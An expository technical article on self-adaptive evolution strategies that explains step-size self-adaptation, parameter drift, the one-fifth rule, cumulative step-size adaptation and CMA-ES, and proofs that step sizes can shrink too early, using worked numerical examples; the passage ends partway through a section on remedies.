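# When search processes tune their own search: what happens to the objective

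## Self-tuning search and the three ways it can go wrong

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good solutions to a problem by loosely imitating natural selection. It makes random changes to candidate solutions, scores the results and keeps the better ones. Its success depends on settings such as the size of the random changes, and a setting that works well at the start of a run often works badly at the end. Researchers have therefore built algorithms that adjust their own settings as they run, often by letting the settings evolve along with the solutions. These algorithms have to improve both their solutions and their settings, but the selection pressure that improves the solutions does not always improve the settings.

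### The basic loop

Evolution strategies, the branch of the field with the longest record of self-tuning, began with physical apparatus at the Technical University of Berlin in the 1960s. Beyer and Schwefel's *Evolution strategies* (2002) describes how the founders adjusted a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow in June 1964. They changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and kept the new arrangement if it was no worse than the old one. Otherwise, they went back to the old one. This worked better than changing one variable at a time or following an estimated slope.

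The same loop works on numbers. Suppose the task is to find the pair (x₁, x₂) that minimizes x₁² + x₂². The answer is (0, 0).

1. Start from a parent, say (3, 4). Its score is 25, and lower is better.
2. Make four offspring by adding a random amount to each number. The amounts come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the step size. With σ = 1 the offspring might be (2.4, 4.3), (3.9, 3.2), (2.1, 3.5) and (3.2, 5.1).
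3. Score them with the fitness function, the rule that gives each candidate its score. The results are 24.25, 25.45, 16.66 and 36.25.
4. Make the best one, (2.1, 3.5), the next parent, and repeat.

The object parameters x₁ and x₂ make up the solution. The step size σ is a strategy parameter, which controls how offspring vary but is not part of the solution. A step size of 1 works well at a distance of 5 from the target, but at a distance of 0.1 almost every such step overshoots. Beyer and Schwefel show this effect on the same kind of function with ten variables, each starting at 10, and σ fixed at 1. The score improves for a while and then nearly stops improving, although the strategy provably reaches the target eventually. If σ is very small, about half of all changes are improvements, but each improvement is tiny.

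Selection comes in two forms. In (μ,λ) or "comma" selection, μ parents produce λ offspring, and the best μ offspring replace the parents, however good the parents were. In (μ+λ) or "plus" selection, the old parents compete too, so the search never loses its best solution. The worked example gives the same result under both. If all four offspring had scored worse than 25, plus selection would have kept (3, 4), while comma selection would have moved to the best of the offspring.

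Hans-Paul Schwefel, one of the founders, argued for discarding good solutions because an earlier strategy that replaced one candidate at a time tended to shrink its step size "whether this is appropriate or not". By Beyer and Schwefel's account, many people in the 1970s thought the idea perverse. Under plus selection, a good solution with a poor step size can survive indefinitely, whereas comma selection gives each step size only one generation to produce offspring worth keeping. Schwefel also argued for a surplus of offspring. If about one mutation in five is an improvement when σ is right, each parent needs at least five offspring; with fewer, selection favours smaller steps because they succeed more often. With comma selection, however, the search can move away from the optimum when σ is too large, while plus selection at worst stagnates.

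### Who or what sets the step size

*Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Eiben, Hinterding and Michalewicz, 1999) gave the field its usual vocabulary. It distinguishes tuning, which means choosing settings before a run and keeping them fixed, from control, which means changing them during the run. It divides control into deterministic, adaptive and self-adaptive forms.

| Form of control | What drives the change | Example for the step size |
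|---|---|---|
| Preset schedule (deterministic) | Elapsed time | σ = 1 − 0.9·t/T, which falls from 1 to 0.1 over T generations |
| Feedback rule (adaptive) | A measurement of how the search is going | Raise σ if more than one fifth of recent mutations were improvements; lower it if fewer were |
| Self-adaptation | Survival of the candidates that carry the setting | Each candidate has its own σ, which its offspring inherit with a random change |

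The feedback rule in the table is the one-fifth rule of Ingo Rechenberg, another of the Berlin founders. He calculated the success rate that gives the fastest progress on two simple functions, about 0.27 for a bowl-shaped function and 0.184 for a narrow corridor, and chose 0.2 as a compromise.

Self-adaptation needs no target of this kind. Each offspring first gets a mutated step size σ (in the standard log-normal rule, the parent's σ times a random positive factor), which then sets the size of the changes to its object parameters. Selection depends only on the resulting solution's score, but solutions are inherited together with their step sizes, so step sizes that tend to produce good solutions spread. The order matters because if the solution changed first, a surviving candidate would carry a step size that had played no part in producing it.

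Rechenberg proposed this coupling in his 1973 book, alongside the one-fifth rule. *Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies* (Meyer-Nieberg, 2007) reports that he compared the two on the bowl and the corridor and found that the population with inherited step sizes converged faster. Inherited step sizes also worked on problems that did not suit the one-fifth rule. Schwefel then gave the method its standard form. *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence* (Rudolph, 2001) credits Schwefel's 1977 book with the log-normal factor and with placing the step size in each candidate's genome. One precursor dates from 1967, when Reed, Toombs and Barricelli evolved players of a simplified poker game. Half of each player's genome consisted of strategy parameters, including its probability of mutation.

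Rudolph counts the one-fifth rule as a simple version of self-adaptation, whereas in the terminology of Eiben and colleagues it is a feedback rule. This difference affects how to read Rudolph's proof about premature convergence, because the proof concerns a rule of the one-fifth type.

Self-adaptation can bring large gains. *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (2016) analyses strings of bits that each carry their own mutation rate. On one specially built function, a search that uses any fixed rate or a uniform mixture of rates takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while self-adaptation is efficient. This result depends on the rate at which the mutation rate itself mutates, which the experimenter has to set. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) notes that researchers seldom use self-adaptation on problems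 with discrete variables, and counts only two analyses of its running time besides an early convergence proof.

### What a search may change

Step size is the mildest thing a search can change about itself. Eiben and colleagues list six components that can change during a run, including the population, the selection method and the fitness function. To judge whether a search stays on its objective, it helps to order these changes by how close they are to the score.

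The step size lies furthest away. A candidate may carry one σ for all its variables or one for each, and it may also carry parameters that tilt the cloud of mutations in a preferred direction. The full version has N(N+1)/2 strategy parameters for N variables, which makes 55 for a problem with ten. None of them enters the score. If a candidate consists of a solution x and a step size σ, then

eval(x, σ) = f(x).

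The pair (3, 4) scores 25 whether its σ is 0.01 or 100.

A search can also tune its variation operators, the procedures that turn parents into offspring. William Spears added a bit to each candidate that determined which of two recombination methods would apply to it. Performance improved, but Meyer-Nieberg reports that Spears attributed the gain to the greater diversity from having two operators available, not to the evolution of the bit. Eiben and colleagues describe a more ambitious system that stacks populations of programs in levels. Programs at the bottom solve the problem, and programs at higher levels serve as the recombination operators. Neither system changes the fitness function for the problem.

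A search may also change a learning rule. Some candidates keep changing after the search creates them. A neural network that controls a robot, for example, may alter its connections during its trial. An outer search can then evolve the rule for these changes, judging each rule by the performance it leads to. Beyer and Schwefel describe a general two-level arrangement for evolution strategies, in which several inner searches run in isolation for γ generations before an outer search keeps the best of them. The task's fitness function can again stay the same, but the designer now has to choose γ. If the outer search selects after 50 generations, a way of searching that improves results only after 500 has no advantage. Beyer and Schwefel advise increasing γ in proportion to the number of strategy parameters.

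Changing the evaluator is a different matter, because the evaluator is what computes the score. Many problems come with constraints, and a common method adds a penalty for breaking them:

eval(x) = f(x) + W · penalty(x),

where lower is better and the weight W says how much violations count. W looks like one more setting to self-adapt. If each candidate carries its own W, however, the score becomes f_W(x), and a mutation that lowers W improves the score of a rule-breaking candidate without any change to the solution. Eiben and colleagues call this "cheating" and single it out as the crucial difference between self-adapting a step size and self-adapting a constraint weight.

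The problem has at least one remedy. In *Solving CSPs using self-adaptive constraint weights*, Eiben, Jansen and colleagues (2000) put the weights into the genome but compared candidates only in small tournaments, where each constraint was given the highest weight that any competing candidate carried for it. Suppose one candidate breaks two constraints and gives both a weight of 1, while a rival breaks only one of them and gives both a weight of 10. Under their own weights, the penalties are 2 and 10, so the worse candidate wins. Under the shared maximum, the penalties are 20 and 10, so it loses. In tests on 250 random problems with 15 variables, the best version solved all the easy ones. Near the boundary where such problems stop having solutions, it succeeded in 7 to 55 per cent of runs, depending on the mix of constraints. The experiment didn't test candidates that were compared using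 their own weights, so it shows that evolved weights can work under this rule, but not how far the rule stopped candidates from gaining an advantage by lowering their weights.

Something outside the genome can also change the evaluator. In a method called "stepwise adaptation of weights", the program periodically checks the best candidate and raises the weights of the constraints that candidate still violates. Eiben and van Hemert (1999), in *SAW-ing EAs*, acknowledge that redefining the fitness function means redefining the problem. They report that scores get worse in the short run but the search benefits in the long run. This is safe because a solution that breaks no constraint has a penalty of zero under any set of positive weights, so the changes reorder only the imperfect candidates. A changing fitness function therefore doesn't prove that the objective has been lost. Much depends on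 whether a candidate's own mutations can change the function, and on whether the best solutions remain the best afterward.

### Drift, early convergence and exploitation

A self-tuning search can lose its objective, settle too early, or score well without doing the task. A fourth term, parameter drift, refers to changes in the settings that may occur during the search.

Parameter drift is a change in strategy parameters caused by chance or by a bias in the operators, not by the usefulness of the new values. For example, when random error is much larger than the real differences between scores, survival becomes nearly random and the step size wanders. This kind of drift is harmless as long as the step size stays within its useful range.

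Objective drift is a shift in what the search process effectively selects for, away from the intended objective, which is what the designer wants. It occurs if constraint weights are left unprotected in the genome and the search starts selecting for low weights rather than satisfied constraints.

A search converges prematurely when it stops producing useful variation before finding the best solution it could reach. Rudolph proved that a search using plus selection and a rule like the one-fifth rule can shrink its steps so fast near a suboptimal solution that, with positive probability, it never leaves, even in unlimited time.

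Evaluator exploitation is getting a high score through a flaw in the evaluator instead of by doing the task, as when a simulated robot gains speed from an error in the simulator's physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes two sources of such surprises. Sometimes the software has a bug. Other times the program correctly computes the score the experimenter specified, but that score doesn't capture what the experimenter wanted. The collection notes that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than achieving the desired outcome. This can happen without any drift, even in a search with fixed settings, because the gap between the fitness function and the intended objective exists from the first generation.

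In a classical evolution strategy, the fitness function lies outside the genome, so evolving the step sizes cannot change it. Selection acts on a step size σ only through the solutions it produces. Consider a candidate on top of a low hill, with a higher one some distance away. An offspring with a tiny σ lands close to its parent and loses almost no fitness. An offspring with a large σ usually lands somewhere worse, though one in a thousand might reach the higher hill. In nearly every generation the tiny step size survives and the large one dies out, although only the large one could lead to a better solution. The search ends on the lower hill even though the fitness function ranks the two hills correctly throughout. Beyer and Schwefel call this behaviour "opportunism", and Meyer-Nieberg traces it to the fact that self-adaptation uses selection information from just one generation.

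## How a mutation step size evolves, and where its drift comes from

Under self-adaptation, a step size σ survives if the solution it produced scores well, but that score also depends on luck. Whether σ moves toward useful values or drifts randomly depends on how closely the score is related to σ. The strength of that relationship varies with the shape of the function, the number of parents and some seemingly harmless details of the arithmetic.

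### One generation in numbers

In symbols, the log-normal rule works as follows.

1. σ′ = σ · exp(τ·N(0,1)), where N(0,1) is a random draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. x′ = x + σ′ · N(0, I), which means that every variable changes by its own normal draw, multiplied by the new step size.
3. The algorithm ranks the offspring by f(x′) alone. The best ones pass on both x′ and σ′.

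The learning rate τ determines how much step sizes differ between siblings. It is usually 1/√(2n) for a problem with n variables. The exponential keeps σ positive and makes it equally likely to double or halve.

The parent is again (3, 4), with σ = 1, and the task is to minimize x₁² + x₂². With two variables, τ is 0.5. Four offspring might be as follows.

| Offspring | Draw for σ | New σ′ | Draws for the position | New position | Score |
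|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.49 | (−1.0, −0.5) | (1.51, 3.25) | 12.9 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.82 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (2.59, 4.41) | 26.2 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.82 | (0.5, 1.0) | (3.91, 5.82) | 49.2 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.61 | (−1.0, −1.0) | (2.39, 3.39) | 17.2 |

If only one offspring survives, it is A, and the next generation starts from (1.51, 3.25) with σ = 1.49. D drew a better direction than A, but its step was too short to beat A. C had the largest step size and came last because its draws pointed away from the target. With the opposite draws, (−0.5, −1.0), C would have landed at (2.09, 2.18) and won with a score of 9.1. σ would then have risen to 1.82.

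Hansen (2006), in *An Analysis of Mutative σ-Self-Adaptation on Linear Fitness Functions*, describes this kind of selection as "indirect and stochastic". A better step size can produce a worse solution by chance, so σ fluctuates even when the method is working. With a single σ, the fluctuations usually do no harm. They become a problem when every variable has its own step size, because a step size can shrink until changes to it no longer affect the score, and selection then cannot increase it again. Hansen expects this, roughly speaking, only when there are more step sizes than parents.

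### Progress on a bowl-shaped function

The function in this example is a small case of the sphere function, the sum of the squares of all variables. Hans-Georg Beyer worked out the theory of self-adaptation on it in the 1990s, and Meyer-Nieberg extended the theory to several parents. It measures the step size relative to the distance R from the target, as σ* = σn/R. For one parent and a large number of variables, the expected progress per generation, scaled in the same way, is

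φ* = c·σ* − σ*²/2.

Here c is the expected value of the largest of λ standard normal draws, about 1.54 for ten offspring. The first term is the gain from picking the best offspring. The second is the loss from sideways movement, which in many dimensions nearly always leads away from the target. Progress is fastest at σ* = c and stops at σ* = 2c. With ten offspring, 100 variables and a distance of 10, the best σ is about 0.15, and the search then covers about 1.2 per cent of the remaining distance each generation. To keep this rate, σ has to shrink in proportion to R.

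Self-adaptation manages this. The expected relative change of σ in one generation is approximately

ψ = τ²(½ + e − c·σ*),

where e is another constant that depends on the numbers of parents and offspring. If σ* is small, the bracket is positive and σ grows. If σ* is large, σ shrinks. A step size near zero is therefore an unstable state on the sphere, and a search that has let its steps become far too short will lengthen them again. In a model that leaves out random fluctuations, Meyer-Nieberg showed that σ* settles at a level where the search still makes progress, whatever the value of τ, unless nearly all offspring survive. The distance then shrinks by a roughly constant factor per generation, which the literature calls linear or log-linear convergence.

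The time needed to correct a badly chosen σ is proportional to 1/τ², so with the usual τ it grows in proportion to the number of variables. Fluctuations in σ also slow the search, and in experiments progress always stayed below the theoretical maximum.

### Why a good score need not go with a good step size

On a linear function, the score rises in one direction without end, so the step size should keep growing. Hansen chose this function as a minimal test because every smooth function looks linear at a small enough scale. A search whose steps have become much too short is effectively on a linear slope, and it can recover only if its step-size control lengthens the steps there.

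In Hansen's experiments, a single parent with 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 10 offspring climbed a slope in ten variables, with 19 runs for each number. With three or more offspring, log σ rose steadily. With two, it went up and down without any trend, and the score improved more and more slowly relative to the other strategies. Two offspring are enough for the task itself, since two or three are the best choice on a slope when the step size stays constant.

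The explanation is a symmetry. On a slope, each offspring is equally likely to land above or below its parent, whatever its step size. With two offspring there are three cases:

- One lands above the parent and one below. The upper one wins regardless of the step sizes, so selection has no effect on σ.
- Both land above the parent. The one with the larger step size will usually have landed higher, so selection favours the larger σ.
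- Both land below the parent. The one with the larger step size will usually have landed lower, so selection favours the smaller σ.

The case with both above and the case with both below are mirror images, each with probability one quarter, so the effects of selection on σ in the two cases cancel. Selection therefore leaves the distribution of step sizes unchanged. Log σ changes only through its own mutations, which raise and lower it equally, so it performs a random walk. This is pure parameter drift, and it occurs on a function where it is clear what σ should do.

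The mirror argument also works for larger populations. On a linear function, reflecting all the offspring through their starting point reverses their ranking but leaves each one's step size unchanged. The reflected population is just as likely as the original, so the i-th best and i-th worst offspring have the same distribution of σ, and the correlation between score and step size is zero. Large steps collect at both ends of the ranking because a long step, like that of offspring C in the example, is as likely to put an offspring first as last.

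The change in σ then depends on how many of the ranked offspring survive. Hansen simulated about 50,000 generations with 20 offspring. On average, the few best and the few worst had larger step sizes than their parents, but the fifth best had a smaller one. If fewer than ten survive, the large steps at the top outweigh the smaller ones below them and σ grows. If exactly ten survive, the average of log σ stays the same. If more than ten survive, selection keeps the whole middle of the ranking and discards large steps at the bottom, so σ shrinks. In general, when μ of λ offspring survive, σ grows if and only if μ is less than λ/2.

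This theorem has two conditions. The population of offspring must be symmetrical, which it is if they all start from the average of the parents' positions, and neither mutation nor recombination may shift log σ by itself. Hansen says the failure matters little in practice, because the common variants either keep fewer than half of the offspring or break one of the conditions. The details do matter in the simulations with 20 offspring.

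| What each offspring inherits | Values of μ for which σ grows on a slope |
|---|---|
| Average position, geometric mean of the step sizes | 1 to 9 |
| Average position, step size of one random parent | 1 to 9 |
| Position of one parent, step size of another chosen independently | 1 to 11 |
| Position and step size of the same parent | 1 to 17 |
| Average position, arithmetic mean of the step sizes | 1 to 20 |

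The method works with up to 17 parents, rather than 11, when offspring inherit a position together with the step size that produced it. In single runs with 12 parents and ten variables, σ rose steadily when offspring inherited the two together and fell steadily when they inherited them separately. The link between solutions and step sizes, on which the whole method depends, therefore affects the outcome here, but common forms of recombination break it.

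The limit of λ/2 applies to ridge functions as well as to perfectly straight slopes. A ridge function's score rises slowly along a crest and falls away on both sides. Arnold and MacLeod (2006), in *Step Length Adaptation on Ridge Functions*, found that self-adaptation with geometric averaging failed to produce useful step sizes on these functions once half or more of the offspring survived.

### Two ways of averaging step sizes

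With an arithmetic mean, σ grows even when all 20 offspring survive. Selection then does nothing, so the growth must come from the averaging.

If two of the four offspring in the worked example survive instead of one, they are A and D, with step sizes of 1.49 and 0.61. Taking their arithmetic mean raises σ from the parent's value of 1 to 1.05, while taking their geometric mean, the square root of the product, lowers it to 0.95. The arithmetic mean of unequal positive numbers is always larger than the geometric mean, so arithmetic averaging pushes log σ upward in every generation. In Hansen's simulations of this variant on a slope, σ grew by a factor of between 1.06 and 1.60 per generation, depending on the number of parents.

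Hansen considers the geometric mean more natural for averaging step sizes. The geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.0001 is 0.001, the midpoint one would expect. The arithmetic mean is 0.00505, which is about half the larger value but about fifty times the smaller. Arithmetic averaging is still often more useful, because it counteracts other influences that make steps too short.

The upward push is safe as long as selection can correct it. Hansen uses this push to explain two earlier failures. In 1995 Kursawe reported that searches with 100 separate step sizes diverged, but only when the step sizes were averaged arithmetically. With so many step sizes, selection on each was too weak to offset the push. In 2000 Arnold and Beyer saw σ diverge on a sphere function with strong random noise in the scores, which made selection nearly random. With geometric averaging, σ no longer diverged but became much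 too small. Hansen advises that operators should not bias log σ when selection is random. A small upward bias can help under noise, but designers should work out how large it is and keep it below the growth they would want on a slope.

### The best step for one offspring and for the population

Averaging the parents' positions creates a different problem. The sideways errors of the survivors partly cancel, so the loss term in the formula for progress on the sphere shrinks by a factor of μ:

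φ* = c·σ* − σ*²/(2μ).

The best value of σ* is now μc. With more parents, the search can take longer steps because averaging cancels much of their sideways error. But selection happens before the averaging. An offspring with a large σ has to survive on its own score, with its full sideways error, and the benefit of a large σ appears only once the survivors are combined. As Hansen puts it, selection concerns the fitness of the individual, while the best step size depends on the gain of the whole population. As long as there are far more variables than offspring, the best σ grows roughly in proportion to μ, but the σ that selection favours hardly changes.

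Meyer-Nieberg compared the best σ* with the σ* at which selection and mutation together stop changing σ. The two are close for a single parent. With 60 offspring and any number of parents μ between 5 and 55, the value at which σ stops changing is less than a fifth of the best one, and at worst about 2.3 per cent of it.

Strategies of this kind still work well on the sphere because σ adapts with a delay. The ideal σ keeps falling as the search approaches the optimum, and the actual σ lags behind, so it is larger relative to the current distance than selection alone would make it. A smaller τ means a longer lag and a larger σ*. Meyer-Nieberg calculated the τ whose lag gives the fastest progress, and for the usual ratios of parents to offspring it is close to the standard 1/√(2n). Strategies that average their parents lose speed quickly as τ moves away from this value, while a single-parent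 strategy tolerates a wide range. The lag depends on fast progress, so Hansen expects it to help only on functions where the search can approach the optimum quickly. Hansen considers overly short steps the drawback of self-adaptation that practitioners will meet most often.

Hansen's warning about short steps applies to populations that are small compared with the number of variables. In *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes*, Omeradzic and Beyer (2024) analysed the sphere for populations that are large by that measure, and found that the σ* reached by self-adaptation does increase with the number of parents, in proportion to √μ. They predict that σ* settles at about 0.71 of the largest value that still allows progress if τ is 1/√(2n), and at about 0.94 if τ is half as large. With 100 parents and 100 variables, progress is fastest well below these levels,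 so slow adaptation makes the steps too long.

### An upward bias that stalls the search

In *Bias in Standard Self-Adaptive Evolution Strategies* (2024), Omeradzic and Beyer found that a bias toward larger steps can prevent the search from ever finishing, though it also seems like a protection against settling too early.

The random factor exp(τN(0,1)) has a median of 1, so it raises σ as often as it lowers it. Its mean, however, is exp(τ²/2), which is greater than 1 because the increases are larger than the decreases. With 20 variables and the standard τ, the mean is about 1.013. When selection is random, an excess of 1.3 per cent per generation multiplies the expected σ by about 3.5 in 100 generations. As an alternative, they tested an older rule that draws the factor from a normal distribution:

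σ′ = σ · (1 + τ·N(0,1)).

This factor has a median and mean of 1. It is occasionally negative, but that makes no difference because the position draws are symmetric.

The main test used the Rastrigin function, a bowl with regular ripples on its surface:

f(y) = Σ [yᵢ² + A(1 − cos(αyᵢ))].

A sets the height of the ripples, and α sets how close together they are. The global minimum is at zero, with many local minima around it. The searches had 20 variables, 1,000 parents and 2,000 offspring, with A = 20 and α = 2π. They started with every coordinate at 100 and σ at 1,000. All 100 runs with the log-normal factor stalled at a distance of about 0.5 from the global minimum, with σ near 1, while all 100 runs with the normal factor converged to it.

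The stall happens because the ripples act like noise. A step that spans one or more ripples lands at an arbitrary height within a ripple, which effectively adds a random error to the score. In the limit of infinitely close ripples, the equations for the Rastrigin function become those for a sphere with random noise. Near the bottom of the bowl, this error hides most of the remaining slope. Selection still pulls σ down, but only weakly, while the bias of the log-normal factor pushes it up. The two cancel at σ* = √μ, where progress also stops. A smaller τ does not help, because both effects are proportional to τ² and shrink together. The objective has not drifted, since the fitness function still ranks the global minimum first, but the search cannot make its steps small enough to get there.

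Removing the bias didn't solve every problem. With A = 5 and α = 2π, the log-normal search did not stall. With ripples five times closer together, at α = 10π, it stalled again, while the search with the unbiased normal factor kept reducing σ until it was caught in a local minimum. Omeradzic and Beyer also tested a 100-variable surface with ripples but no bowl. There σ grew without limit in 96 of 100 log-normal runs, and all 100 runs with the normal factor ended in local minima.

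They concede that the bias can be useful. On noisy functions, longer steps make real differences in score easier to detect, and on another rippled test function the bias sometimes helped the search escape local minima. It can also stabilize σ. In their study of large populations, Omeradzic and Beyer also tested a small one, with 10 parents and 20 offspring, on a problem with 100 variables and with τ above its standard value. In 7 of 100 runs with the normal factor, σ collapsed before the search reached its target.

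These results seem to contradict Hansen's because the two analyses measure bias differently. Hansen considers log σ the right measure. On that scale, the log-normal factor is unbiased, since it raises and lowers log σ equally, while the normal factor has a downward bias of about τ²/2 per generation. Omeradzic and Beyer use the mean of σ itself, which makes the normal factor unbiased and the log-normal factor biased upward.

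Averaging largely reconciles the two views. In the Rastrigin experiments, the next σ was the arithmetic mean of the survivors' step sizes. The mean of 1,000 values lies very close to the expected value, so the excess of the log-normal factor entered σ almost in full in every generation. Hansen gets the same total but attributes the drift to the arithmetic averaging rather than the mutation. With a single parent there is no averaging, and log σ is the better guide to a typical run. Beyer and Deb had correctly calculated that the expected σ grows exponentially in Hansen's case of one parent and two offspring, but this growth comes from rare runs with enormous steps, while log σ in a typical run has no consistent trend. If this reading is correct, combining the log-normal factor with geometric averaging should also remove the stall on the Rastrigin function. The 2024 comparison did not test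 this prediction because it used arithmetic averaging throughout.

### Control without competing step sizes

Another solution is to stop step sizes from competing. In 1994 Ostermeier, Gawelczyk and Hansen proposed cumulative step-size adaptation, in which all offspring of a generation share one σ and the algorithm adjusts it based on the search path. Arnold and MacLeod explain that σ should increase if successive steps tend to point in the same direction, because fewer, longer steps could have covered the same distance. It should decrease if successive steps tend to cancel, because the search is going back and forth.

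The algorithm keeps a running record s of recent steps, with older ones gradually fading:

s ← (1 − c)s + √(μc(2 − c)) · z̄

σ ← σ · exp((‖s‖² − n)/(2Dn)).

Here z̄ is the average of the random draws that produced the selected offspring, c is the rate at which old steps fade (not the constant in the progress formula), and D damps the changes in σ. The scaling makes the squared length of s average n when selection is random. With 100 variables, typical settings are c = 0.1 and D = 10. A squared length of 150 then raises σ by 2.5 per cent, and one of 60 lowers it by 2 per cent.

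Cumulative adaptation, like the one-fifth rule, is a feedback rule and not self-adaptation. No step size can spread because of one lucky draw, and random selection doesn't systematically push log σ up or down. The record also uses the average step of all the selected offspring, so it reflects the movement of the whole population. Hansen names cumulative adaptation and competition between whole populations as the two remedies for the conflict between individual and population. He also says cumulative adaptation makes a strategy with one parent and two offspring work well on slopes and spheres with up to at least 1,000 variables. Omeradzic and Beyer found that a search with cumulative adaptation easily reached the minimum of the Rastrigin function on which the log-normal runs stalled.

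Cumulative adaptation isn't always faster than self-adaptation. On a sphere with 100 variables, 100 parents and 200 offspring, Omeradzic and Beyer measured a scaled progress of 3.5 for log-normal self-adaptation with the standard τ, compared with 2.3 for cumulative adaptation with c = 1/√n and 0.7 with c = 1/n. Arnold and MacLeod found that, on ridges with noise above a certain strength, cumulative adaptation drives the step size σ to zero even though longer steps would still make progress.

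The best-known method built on this rule is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, which Hansen and Ostermeier described in full in 2001. It learns both the size and the shape of the cloud of mutations, stretching it in directions in which selected steps have tended to go. It stores the shape in a matrix and controls the overall step length separately, normally by cumulative adaptation. In the current default version, the settings depend on population size. Omeradzic and Beyer showed that when the number of parents, μ, is large, the damping grows in proportion to √(μ/n), so σ adapts more slowly as parents are added.

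These methods worked in practice long before anyone proved that they converge. The usual method of proof is to divide the distance from the optimum by the current step size. If that ratio settles into a stable probability distribution, distance and step size must change at the same exponential rate. Anne Auger used this argument for self-adaptation with one parent on the sphere function. Meyer-Nieberg reports that Auger's proof showed the search either converges or diverges exponentially, but that simulations were needed to determine which happens for a given strategy.

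CMA-ES is harder to analyse because the matrix and the record of past steps evolve along with the position. *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES* (2024) gives conditions under which the logarithm of its distance from the optimum changes at a constant average rate. The suitably scaled process must not split into regions that cannot reach each other, must not run in fixed cycles, and must keep returning to the same typical states. Certain averages must also be finite. The paper describes proving the first two conditions as a step toward a full proof of linear convergence. By November 2026, research had moved on to convergence theorems themselves. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (2026) couples the strategies with quadratic models of the function, and cites a separate work on linear convergence with covariance matrix adaptation.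 Convergence to a local minimum concerns how fast a search descends once it is in a valley, not whether there is a deeper valley elsewhere.

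## Why step sizes can shrink before the best solution is found

At the bottom of a valley, nearly every mutation fails, and most step-size control methods shorten the steps when mutations fail. Whether the search can still jump to a deeper valley depends on how fast the steps shrink.

### The one-fifth rule at a local optimum

Three works published between 1968 and 1973 arrived at the one-fifth rule independently, according to *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization*. A simpler form, which Kern and colleagues defined in 2004, reacts to every offspring instead of a measured success rate:

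- If the offspring is at least as good as its parent, it becomes the new parent and σ ← α·σ.
- If it is worse, the parent stays and σ ← α^(−1/4)·σ.

The constant α is greater than 1. One success offsets four failures, so σ holds steady when one offspring in five succeeds. With α = 1.5, a success lengthens the steps by half and a failure shortens them by about a tenth.

Rudolph placed a search with a rule of this type in the worst possible position. Its single parent sits at the bottom of a valley, a better region lies some distance away, and every point outside that region scores worse than the parent. Under plus selection, the parent moves only if one mutation lands in the better region. Until then every offspring fails, and each failure multiplies σ by a factor γ below 1. After k failures,

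σₖ = σ₀·γᵏ.

A search can end up in this position late in its run on any function whose local optima differ in quality, no matter how many obstacles it has already overcome.

### Infinitely many attempts with a finite total chance

Let pₖ be the chance that the next mutation lands in the better region after k failures. The chance of never escaping is the product of all the chances of failure:

(1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

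If no pₖ equals 1, this product is greater than zero exactly when the sum p₀ + p₁ + … is finite. For example, if pₖ is always 0.01, the sum is infinite and the search eventually escapes. If pₖ instead starts at 0.01 and falls by a tenth with each failure, the sum is only 0.1, and the search has about a 90 per cent chance of never escaping.

The proof therefore comes down to showing that the sum is finite. Rudolph, in *Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence*, did this first for a single variable. Suppose the better region begins at a distance b from the parent and has width w. With normally distributed mutations,

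pₖ ≤ w/(σₖ√(2π)) · exp(−b²/(2σₖ²)).

Each time σₖ shrinks by a constant factor, b²/(2σₖ²) grows by a constant factor. Because this term appears in a negative exponent, the chances fall so quickly that their sum is finite.

Several researchers in the 1990s had proposed replacing the normal distribution with the Cauchy distribution, which produces very long steps far more often. The bound then becomes

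pₖ ≤ (w/π) · σₖ/(σₖ² + b²),

where σₖ now stands for the scale of the Cauchy distribution, since its standard deviation is infinite. Once σₖ is small, the bound is nearly proportional to σₖ. The chances now decline only as fast as the step size itself, by the factor γ per failure, but a geometric series of this kind also has a finite sum. Even heavier tails do not help. The total probability of any distribution is 1, so the density has to fall off faster than 1/x, and for tails that behave like a power of x, Rudolph showed that this makes the sum finite.

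### An example with a barrier of width 4

Suppose the parent is at 0, the better region runs from 4 to 6, and every other point is worse than the parent. The step size starts at 2, and each failure multiplies it by 0.9, which corresponds to α ≈ 1.52 in the one-fifth rule.

| Failures so far | Step size | Chance of escape, normal mutation | Chance of escape, Cauchy mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.1% | 4.5% |
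| 5 | 1.18 | 0.035% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 5 in a billion | 1.8% |
| 20 | 0.24 | less than 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.6% |

With normal mutations, the chance of ever escaping is about 4.5 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the first five attempts. A search that kept σ at 2 would be certain to escape eventually, after 47 attempts on average. With Cauchy mutations, the chance of ever escaping rises to about 40 per cent. Heavy tails therefore help in this example, but the theorem still holds because about 60 per cent of these searches never escape.

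Slower shrinkage has a similar effect. If each failure multiplies σ by 0.99 instead of 0.9, normal mutations escape with a probability of about 31 per cent. The theorem establishes only that the probability of staying is above zero. The actual probability depends on the shrink factor, the width of the barrier and the step size with which the search arrives.

### What the proof covers

The result holds for strategies with several offspring per generation, because making a fixed number of attempts at each step size multiplies a finite sum by at most that number. It also holds if the rule waits for a fixed number of trials before it changes σ. The search can also start elsewhere in the valley instead of exactly at the local optimum. In that case, σ may grow for a while as the search descends, but in the long run it shrinks exponentially.

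The proof's more important restrictions are that it requires plus selection, a success rule and, in several dimensions, mutations with independent components. Rudolph called the extension to dependent components a conjecture that is "not too risky". Rudolph made an even weaker claim about comma selection, seeing no obvious reason why self-adaptive algorithms should behave differently.

This second expectation has some support. Self-adapted step sizes also shrink by a roughly constant factor per generation on the sphere function, and the bottom of most valleys is approximately bowl-shaped, so the same series argument would apply there. But this resemblance doesn't prove the expectation, because σ fluctuates under indirect selection and comma selection can carry the search uphill.

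### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to keep σ between two fixed positive limits. If the mutations can reach every part of the space, each attempt then has some minimum chance of hitting any given region. Rudolph had already proved that searches with plus selection reach the global optimum under this condition, provided the region of better solutions is bounded and has positive volume.

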